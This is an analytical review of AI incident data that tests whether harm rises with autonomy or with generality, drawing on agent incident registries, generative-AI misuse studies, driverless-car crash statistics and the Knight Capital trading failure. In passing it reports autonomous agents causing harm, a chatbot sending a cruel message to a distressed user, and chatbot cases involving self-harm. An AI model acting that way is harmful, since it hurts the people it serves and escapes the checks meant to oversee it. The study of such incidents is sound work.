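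The compilers rate autonomy by what the system did in the incident and ignore how the vendor advertises it. An assistant acts within a user's request. An approval-gated system asks for confirmation before a consequential step. A semi-autonomous system takes several consequential steps without approval, but within a task that someone gave it. A fully autonomous system keeps acting with nobody checking at the time.

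AI incident databases also record whether anyone was harmed. If a researcher shows that an attacker could steal data from a product, the event is recorded as a demonstration, and it counts as realized harm only if someone suffered a consequence.

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself. The share of these with realized harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for approval-gated systems, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These figures look like strong evidence that risk follows autonomy, but they change once the records are split by how each event became public:

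| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
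| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

Each cell gives the number of records with realized harm out of the total. In the top two rows, which cover events in the field, most records involved harm at every level of autonomy: 6 of 7 for assistants, 2 of 2 for approval-gated systems, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous systems and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones. In the next two rows, which cover researchers' findings, almost none did.

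The share of records with realized harm rises with autonomy mostly because the share that are field events rises too. Field events make up 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated systems, 31% for semi-autonomous systems and 56% for fully autonomous ones, and the shares with realized harm are almost the same. Researchers have published many flaws in assistants that nobody is known to have exploited, which lowers the assistants' share. A single security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm.

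Standardization removes a difference in mix by calculating what each group's share would be if every group had the same mix. Field events make up 28% of the 336 records overall. If they made up 28% of every group, and each group kept its own rates of harm for field events and for researchers' findings, the shares would be 25%, 28%, 22% and 31%, in order of increasing autonomy. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar calculation on all 487 records, keeping the four routes to publication separate, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Fully autonomous systems still have the highest share in both calculations, but the share no longer rises steadily with autonomy. The approval-gated figure is especially weak because it relies on so few field events. The 95% confidence interval for their rate of harm, 2 out of 2, runs from 34% to 100%.

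Autonomy could still make a difference despite this result. A failure with no attacker usually becomes public because it hurt someone, as 87 of the registry's 92 such records did. If fully autonomous agents failed ten times as often per task as supervised ones, the registry would contain many more of their failures, but the share that did harm could stay at about 90%. Comparing shares within field events would then miss this difference in failure rates entirely.

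The raw counts of harmful field events are more suggestive. There were 6 for assistants, 2 for approval-gated systems, 40 for semi-autonomous systems and 30 for fully autonomous ones, so 70 of the 78 involved systems that acted without approval for each step. That imbalance is striking if approval-gated agents do a large share of all agent work. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that approval was common in at least one major product, but they count sessions rather than actions, and nobody has comparable figures for the rest of the market.

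Two other features of the registry make it hard to compare levels of autonomy. The 336 records exclude cases in which a person acted on the system's output, which is how an advisory system usually does harm. The full registry has 36 such cases, 31 of them with realized harm. If all 36 involved assistants, adding them would raise the assistants' share from 8% to 32%. The compilers also could not establish which tools the system could use in any of the 487 records, so they can't separate autonomy from authority. A fully autonomous agent in the registry may have done harm because nobody was checking it or because it could reach a production database.

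One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so there is no measure of how often two people labeling independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them a commercial reason to make agents look dangerous. However, they argue against reading the 8% to 54% gradient as an effect of autonomy.

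### Autonomy labels for 9,001 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues have coded autonomy on a much larger scale. They mainly studied whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause, and autonomy was one of many labels they used. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled each of the 9,001 incidents from its records and linked articles, and supported every label with a quotation. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels closely matched a human coder's, with a kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

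The researchers rated autonomy on four levels, based on who stood between the system's action and the people it harmed: human out of the loop, human on the loop, human in the loop, and human support, in which a person uses the system as a tool. Under their rules, the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. A chatbot's cruel message to a distressed user therefore belongs at the highest level of autonomy, whereas the OECD gave GPT-3 a low level.

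The paper reports no breakdown of incidents by autonomy, although its codebook lists autonomy level among the labels in the released dataset. About 43% of the 9,001 incidents involve malicious actors and misuse. Many of these would fall into the lowest level of autonomy, because a fraudster who makes a fake video, for example, is using the system as a tool. A large number of low-autonomy incidents might therefore show only that fraud is common and gets into the news.

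The reliability of the autonomy label is also uncertain. The kappa of 0.92 covers the labels together. In their comparison of two language models, Allmendinger and colleagues reported separate figures for several labels, such as type of risk and company responsible, but not for autonomy. Autonomy may be harder to judge than those labels, since news stories often leave out who was monitoring the system, and the OECD's volunteers often disagreed about autonomy.

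### CSET's claim about capability

Hoffmann's report makes the most direct claim about generality. She writes that "risk of harm correlates only weakly with model capabilities" and argues that policies based on capability overlook harm from simpler systems.

She closely studied more than 200 incidents and identified six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: a developer designs a system to do harm, a user misuses it, or an attacker compromises it. The other three are unintentional: the system fails, the people overseeing it fail, or a system that works as intended does harm because of where it is deployed. She then checked these categories against a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database. AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and biased output, were the most common and were linked to 89 of the 200 incidents.

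Many of her examples involve narrow systems. One is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 18,000 people and found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allocated home care to disabled people miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries, and nobody found the errors until a lawsuit forced an inspection. In Chicago, a system that detected gunshots led to about 70 police dispatches a day and slowed the response to emergency calls.

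COMPAS fits both hypotheses particularly poorly. It is a narrow risk score that a judge reads before deciding, so under either hypothesis it should be among the safest systems. But it could affect thousands of people because courts used it widely and its scores influenced decisions about their liberty.

These cases prove that narrow, simple systems can do serious harm, but they don't establish a weak correlation. Hoffmann gave no system a capability score and calculated no correlation coefficient. Some invented numbers show why cases alone can't settle the matter:

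| | Deployments | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | 100,000 | 200 | 2 |
| General systems | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

Narrow systems account for 91% of the incidents in this example, but general systems are ten times as likely to have one. The real figures could follow this pattern or the reverse, and the database can't show which.

Missing information about the systems involved would make a correlation hard to compute, because a system's generality can't be rated without knowing what the system is. For 48 of the 200 sampled incidents, too little was known about the system for Hoffmann to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary one or built a harmful one.

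Hoffmann's claim also concerns capability rather than generality. Her cases bear on both, because she mostly contrasts specialised systems with advanced general models, but the two would differ in a highly capable narrow system. In her conclusion, she makes the more modest claim that capability, as measured by computing power, is an inadequate predictor of harm. Her cases support that better, since anyone who looked only at large models would have missed COMPAS. She thinks risk depends more on how people design, test, deploy and govern a system, though she doesn't measure that either.

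### Misuse and generative AI

The databases' evidence that risk tracks generality is strongest for misuse. Hoffmann finds that people misuse both specialised and general-purpose systems, but that the AI Incident Database contains more cases involving general-purpose ones. She attributes this to their ability to do many tasks well. For example, hackers backed by North Korea, Iran, Russia and China used ChatGPT for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or other secrets.

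She gives no count for this comparison, and it depends on which systems qualify as general. One of her examples is ElevenLabs' voice generator, which people on the forum 4chan used to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. The tool has one main function, so it would rate as fairly narrow on the scale Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use.

Autonomy can help people misuse a narrow system too. Hoffmann describes trolls who reported TikTok posts by creators from minority groups, knowing that the platform sometimes removes heavily reported posts automatically, without a person checking them first.

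Li and colleagues provide the fullest figures on misuse. Two of them hand-coded 499 incidents involving generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). Someone had used the system maliciously in 198 incidents. Problems with how people used the system, including malicious use, came up 301 times, compared with 118 for problems in development and evaluation, such as false statements that the system presents as fact. Most of the harm fell on people who had never used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes.

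Their breakdown by type of output complicates the argument that breadth leads to misuse:

| Output | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Text | 219 |
| Images | 93 |
| Video | 76 |
| Audio | 49 |
| More than one type | 62 |

Malicious use was the most common problem for every type of output except text, where false statements were prominent. Such misuse was most prominent among systems that can produce convincing fakes of real people, many of which do little else. If breadth were the main cause of misuse, misuse should have been the most common problem for text systems, which can do the widest range of work. Image generators are arguably broad too, because they can depict almost anything. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tools behind fake nude images, they found that people had built those tools on openly available models such as Stable Diffusion. The tools that did the harm each had one purpose,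 although a broad model made them possible.

Li and colleagues' study has no comparison group of narrow systems, so it can't show that generative AI causes more misuse than other AI. They do contrast their results with those of Velázquez and colleagues (2024), who examined 639 incidents across AI in general and found that most harmed the person using the system. The contrast is suggestive, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify incidents, so some of the difference may come from the classification method.

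Li and colleagues recorded physical harm only nine times in the 499 incidents, including five cases of loss of life. This low number probably reflects the systems' limited authority more than their generality, because a text generator can physically hurt someone only through what a person does next, whereas a car or robot can do it directly. The number may also be out of date, since Mengesha and colleagues found recent entries on chatbots and self-harm. It is also partly speculative, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report didn't establish whether anyone suffered.

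Popularity could explain many of the incidents that involve general systems. In Allmendinger and colleagues' larger dataset, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite.

### What a regression would need

To separate autonomy from generality, an analyst would need records of deployments, including the many in which nothing went wrong. Each record would need the amount of use, the system's autonomy in that deployment, the breadth of the product and of the model behind it, its authority, how well it does the job, and how much is at stake. It would also need the date and any incidents, with losses in a common unit. The analyst could then fit an equation for the number of incidents:

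log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b₁ × autonomy + b₂ × generality + b₃ × (autonomy × generality) + c × authority + other factors

Here b₁ and b₂ measure how each property changes the incident rate when the other factors stay fixed, and b₃ measures the interaction between the two properties. Because the equation uses logarithms, b₃ is positive only if the ratio of general systems' incident rate to narrow systems' incident rate grows as autonomy rises.

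A second equation would model severity among deployments that had an incident. It would have to include incidents that never made the news. Suppose supervised and autonomous systems have equally severe incidents, half costing $1,000 and half costing $1 million. If newspapers report every incident with an autonomous system but only the $1 million ones with supervised systems, the average recorded loss will be about $500,000 for autonomous systems and $1 million for supervised ones. A regression on press reports would then show that autonomy halves severity, even though it has no effect.

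The data would also need to include enough narrow autonomous systems and enough general supervised ones to separate the two effects. If autonomy and generality had a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated effect would be 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the analyst would need roughly five times as much data for the same precision.

The people who rate autonomy and generality shouldn't know how each deployment turned out. Someone who has just read about a death may judge the system more autonomous, and language models can make the same kind of mistake. The MIT AI Risk Repository includes autonomy in a separate national-security assessment of each incident, so someone could already compare those ratings with the tracker's severity scores. But if a model derives both from the same news story, a dramatic account could raise both scores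 and make them correlate even if autonomy and severity are unrelated.

It isn't clear that anyone has regressed severity on both autonomy and generality. None of the studies described above did, and their data wouldn't support it. Kumar and colleagues have autonomy ratings but no exposure figures, and they left out the narrow systems that decide who qualifies for loans or benefits. Allmendinger and colleagues have autonomy levels and types of harm, but no severity scale or generality ratings. Li and colleagues studied only generative AI, and Giudici and colleagues used severity scores to compare kinds of harm.

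New reporting laws may not fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most extreme events. Road vehicles have better data than most AI systems because their crash records can be compared with miles driven.

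## Road vehicles at different levels of autonomy

Driving makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of autonomy on risk from that of generality. A car driven by a person, a car that steers itself under supervision and a driverless taxi all do the same job, so generality hardly changes while autonomy goes from none to almost complete.

Mileage records are the other advantage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses autonomous vehicles as a test case because California collects both collision reports and autonomous mileage from companies that test them. The AI Incident Database alone would have provided little data. It contained 75 vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of those months.

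### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo runs taxis with no human driver in several US cities. The cars are at SAE Level 4, so they need no driver within set places and conditions. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in the five metropolitan areas that the company's safety analysis covers. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. That is about 3 serious crashes instead of an expected 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of an expected 1,024. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

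Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where the taxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Roughly 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate by nearly half. They make no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

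The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so in this example, comparing it with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

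The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Insurance data suggest that newer cars explain little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 25.3 million driverless miles, which led to nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. There were 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest generation of cars.

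Other weaknesses are harder to correct. Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for time of day with its mileage data, although crash rates are higher late at night. The estimate of unreported crashes is also national, and reporting may differ between cities.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, used a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with the crash reports that companies running Level 4 vehicles filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. IIHS then excluded 241 that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or lacked a usable description.

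The researchers then read the other 736 descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driverless, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%.

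These judgements are subjective, but counting every "maybe" as a crash makes Waymo look worse. The comparison also has limitations that favour Waymo. The human figures cover whole urban areas, including places where Waymo didn't operate, and Waymo supplied its own mileage figures. Nearly half of the crashed Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury.

Austin was the exception, with 3.60 Waymo crashes per million miles, slightly above the human rate of 3.48. But Waymo's rate there comes from only two crashes in 555,000 driverless miles, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury-crash rate was 84% below its benchmark.

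The two sources disagree much more about human drivers than about Waymo. The table gives injury crashes per million miles, with IIHS's human rates for 2021–2024:

| Area | Waymo, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | Not studied |
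| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.49 |

In Phoenix, the correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the gap between the two human crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times IIHS's rate, mostly because Waymo compares itself with people driving on the city's busiest streets, while IIHS includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. The choice of benchmark greatly affects the size of Waymo's advantage but doesn't reverse it. Even against IIHS's lower rates, Waymo had between 47% and 63% fewer injury crashes in each of the four cities. That comparison is biased against Waymo, because Waymo's count includes injuries that the police never recorded.

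Neither source can show whether Waymo causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the rate in IIHS's data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone, so at most about three were fatal. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

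### What kinds of crash driverless cars have

Driverless cars in crashes are rarely the ones that hit something, although they should often be if removing the driver let harmful errors through. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types in federal reports on automated vehicles with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports, but it can't show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often overall.

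Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large, depending on which minor crashes Jang excluded. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human one. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. Human drivers as a group are in the front and rear vehicles equally often.

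A car that brakes abruptly could produce the same ratio by making other drivers run into it. IIHS's per-mile figures are evidence against that explanation, at least for Waymo. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often, although the second estimate is imprecise.

The companies' descriptions of their own crashes may also be slanted. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions. In 26 of the crashes used to test the model, contact data indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result. The IIHS researchers relied on the companies' descriptions to decide who hit whom, so some of the same slant may have affected their results.

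### Supervised driving and Tesla Autopilot

At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. Safety therefore depends on how many of the system's errors the driver catches. IIHS warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising a car wears down attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

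Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 of them, mostly because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or there wasn't enough information. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the remaining 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system.

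For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could determine how long the hazard had been visible before impact. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19, according to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). A car at 65 miles per hour covers nearly 480 feet in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had all passed Tesla's checks that they were paying attention.

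Autopilot's design was part of the problem. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. Rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. Cars at the same level of autonomy can therefore differ greatly in how they monitor their drivers.

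Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. By April 2024, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, citing 20 further crashes.

The investigation shows that supervision can fail, but not how often. A driver who notices a mistake and brakes in time leaves no crash report, so NHTSA's sample can't be used to estimate the share of errors that drivers catch. The agency also couldn't calculate Autopilot's crash rate, because Tesla mostly learns of a crash only if it sets off an airbag or similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment.

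### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Tesla says that its newer supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. This may overstate how many crashes partial automation prevents, because drivers choose when to switch it on. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on highways and four on city streets, and drive 30% of their miles on highways. They would average 3.1 crashes per million miles. A system that is exactly as safe as they are on both kinds of road, but drives 58% of its miles on highways, would average about 2.3, roughly a quarter fewer.

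In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) argues that the company's safety record is getting worse. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in federal reports on Tesla's driver-assistance systems from January to September 2026. Crashes rose 160% from a year earlier on highways and 186% on other roads. Motorhead calculates that crashes grew faster than mileage.

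If so, the rate per mile rose, but that doesn't show whether the same drivers would have crashed less without the system. According to Tesla's safety reports, city streets also grew from 36% to 42% of FSD's mileage, which could account for part of the rise. To find out whether partial automation helps, researchers would need to compare similar drivers on similar roads with the system on and off, a comparison that neither Tesla's headline figure nor its critic's count provides.

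### Why federal crash counts are not comparable

It is tempting to compare supervised and driverless cars by counting the crashes in NHTSA's database, but companies have to report many more kinds of crash for driverless cars. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these rules:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or a trip to hospital | Report | Report |
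| Vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report | Report |
| Airbag deployment | Report | Report |
| Vehicle needs towing | No report | Report |
| More than $1,000 of property damage | No report | Report |

Suppose a supervised fleet and a driverless fleet each have 100 ordinary police-reported crashes. At the national average, about 18 in each fleet would involve an airbag deployment. The supervised cars' manufacturer would have to report those 18, plus any others that sent someone to hospital or hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The driverless operator would have to report nearly all 100. A simple count would therefore make the driverless fleet look several times as dangerous. The mismatch was greater before June 2025, because driverless operators also had to report trivial scrapes.

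Driverless operators are also more likely to know about their crashes than manufacturers of Level 2 cars are. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, private owners drive most Level 2 cars, and the manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner reports it. Tesla collects more data from its cars than many rivals do, so its crash count may be higher partly because it misses fewer crashes.

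Towing is a less reliable sign of serious damage when a car has no driver. Operators often have to retrieve a driverless car after minor damage because it can't resume driving by itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

The rules also count a crash if the system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds, so a person may have taken over well before the impact. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, so its counts can't be converted to crashes per mile unless a company volunteers that figure.

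### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began removing the human safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. These cars run a modified version of FSD, and Tesla has to report their crashes under the same rules as Waymo, which makes them easier to compare with Waymo's cars than with Tesla's supervised ones. Motorhead counts 24 crashes without a monitor over nearly two million miles through September 2026, or about 12 per million miles. Jang's pricing study counted 648 Waymo crashes in the same federal database over 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million.

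Tesla's rate is roughly double Waymo's. It is based on only 24 crashes, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 8 to 18 per million, but the whole interval is above Waymo's rate. However, the fleets drove in different places, and Tesla's had far less experience. These rates include many minor crashes, so they can't be compared with IIHS's figure of 4.06 for human drivers.

Motorhead counts another 19 crashes with a monitor in the car but gives no mileage for them, so nobody can calculate whether Tesla's crash rate rose or fell when the monitors left.

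Tesla reported that a remote employee was driving the car in five of its crashes. In four of those, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged, so an analyst who relied on that label would put these crashes in the highest category of autonomy even though a person was driving.

A short record can also look more reassuring than it is. In July 2026, a Tesla executive said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At IIHS's rate, an average human driver would have a 57% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. A crash count can also look more alarming than it is. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight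 crashes in the first two months of service of Tesla's newest robotaxi, but the crash rate could be high or low depending on how far the cars had driven.

### The Cruise crash and rare severe failures

A driverless car with a low crash rate can still make mistakes that a human driver probably wouldn't. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an unoccupied driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her, which probably made her injuries worse. A human driver could have stopped and checked where she was.

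Cruise stopped all driverless operations that month, and NHTSA later penalised it for failing to report the crash fully. One crash shut down the whole fleet because every car ran similar software and might have made the same mistake, whereas other drivers stay on the road after one human driver drags a pedestrian.

Supervision hasn't prevented severe failures either. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver on board.

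Such cases can't establish how often severe failures happen. Cruise didn't publish enough mileage for IIHS to calculate its crash rate. Waymo's crashes have so far been both less frequent and less severe than those in its human benchmark. About 1.6% of its injury crashes were serious, compared with 5.7% in the benchmark. Part of that difference arises because some Waymo cars are empty. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure anyone.

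### The breadth of the operating domain

For road vehicles, the closest counterpart to generality is the breadth of the operating domain, the places and conditions in which a vehicle's designers intend it to drive. The domain is narrow for a shuttle that follows one fixed route and broad for a car that can drive on any road in any weather. Both vehicles only drive, so even the car is much less general than a language model, which can do many kinds of tasks.

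Waymo's crash rate has stayed low as its domain has grown. Its June results (Waymo, 2026) covered airport trips, a larger service area around San Francisco and, for the first time, Atlanta. The reductions in injury crashes and airbag crashes were both 82%, and neither changed in the next update. Waymo's injury-crash rates also vary less between cities than those of human drivers. Its highest city rate is 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 3.4 times for the human benchmarks.

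However, Waymo chooses where to expand and reviews its system's safety before expanding. The record therefore shows that a company can carefully broaden its system's operating domain without more crashes per mile, but it doesn't rule out that a broader domain adds risk. None of the cities gets much snow, and IIHS's study period included no driverless freeway trips.

Jang's pricing study calculated how much weight an insurer setting prices in a new city should give to that city's own Waymo crashes and how much to the average across cities. Even after 116 million miles, the study gave the city's own record only 12% to 46% of the weight. Each software update also changes the driving system that the insurer is covering, so data from earlier miles become less informative.

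Generality could make AI systems riskier mainly when people use them in ways their designers hadn't intended, and this kind of use caused harm in some Autopilot crashes. Tesla designed Autopilot's automatic steering for highways without cross traffic, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA. In July 2023, a Tesla on a rural Virginia highway hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and the crash was fatal. Many of the 145 crashes on slippery roads also happened in conditions where Tesla didn't recommend using Autopilot. Waymo's cars can't leave their approved areas, whereas Tesla drivers could largely decide where to use Autopilot.

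### Does risk rise with autonomy on the road?

Waymo's low crash rate and Autopilot's deaths might suggest that driverless cars are safer than supervised ones. But a comparison between Waymo and Tesla changes autonomy, breadth and engineering all at once:

| | Waymo taxis | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla supervised cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | Nobody in the car | Nobody in the car, since monitors left | The driver |
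| Where the car drives | Limited areas | Limited areas | Almost any road |
| Who runs the car | Waymo | Tesla | A private owner |
| Driving software | Waymo's | Modified FSD | Autopilot or FSD |

Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis have similar autonomy, so autonomy can't explain why Tesla's reported crash rate is about twice Waymo's. Differences in engineering, experience and location are more likely causes. Tesla's robotaxis and supervised cars have the same developer, but they drive in different places and their crashes are reported under different rules.

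Chen and Shladover (2024) avoid some of these problems. According to Jang's pricing study, they compared crash rates within San Francisco for human Uber drivers, supervised automated vehicles, driverless Waymo cars and driverless Cruise cars. Using one city limits the effect of location, and separating the two driverless fleets keeps one company's engineering from being mistaken for the effect of autonomy in general. The supervised and driverless groups still differ in more than supervision, because companies often keep safety drivers in cars whose software isn't ready to run without them.

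Risk on the road does not rise steadily with autonomy, since Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers, according to both Waymo's and IIHS's figures. It is unclear whether risk falls steadily, because no comparable crash rate exists for Level 2. Risk could be highest at intermediate levels, where the car drives well enough for people to stop watching but still needs their supervision. The Autopilot investigation makes this plausible but can't confirm it without a crash rate.

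Waymo's record also doesn't show that removing supervision makes a car safer. Waymo took the driver out only after deciding that its system was good enough, so its high autonomy is partly a result of its low error rate. Comparing Waymo with ordinary drivers tests whether a machine can replace a person, but not whether a safety driver would prevent still more crashes. Testing that would require crash rates for Waymo's cars with and without a safety driver. IIHS found 25 police-reportable crashes in Waymo's supervised cars, but Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless ones.

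## Losses from automated trading

Trading programs are highly autonomous but narrow, so their failures help test whether a system must be general to do severe harm. The programs in the best-documented failures followed fixed rules, so they count as AI only under a broad definition. Those failures can still show what happens when a system acts quickly and nobody checks its actions.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

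Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. In its 2013 case *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed how SMARS failed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

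SMARS still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders endlessly if anything activated it.

In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

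At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of other shares. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

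People were watching the whole time. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While SMARS was still trading, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

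Knight had people on the loop who had 45 minutes to act, and one of their interventions made the problem worse. Speed was part of the difficulty, but Knight had also given staff no guidance on when to disconnect SMARS, which they could have done long before they understood the fault.

The average loss was only about $115 a trade, so a reviewer checking trades one by one might have found few of them alarming. The total loss became huge because SMARS made nearly 1,500 trades a second and nothing capped the combined position.

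### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Knight's loss began with a malfunction, but in the Flash Crash the main programs seem to have worked as their owners intended. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes at length from the official joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

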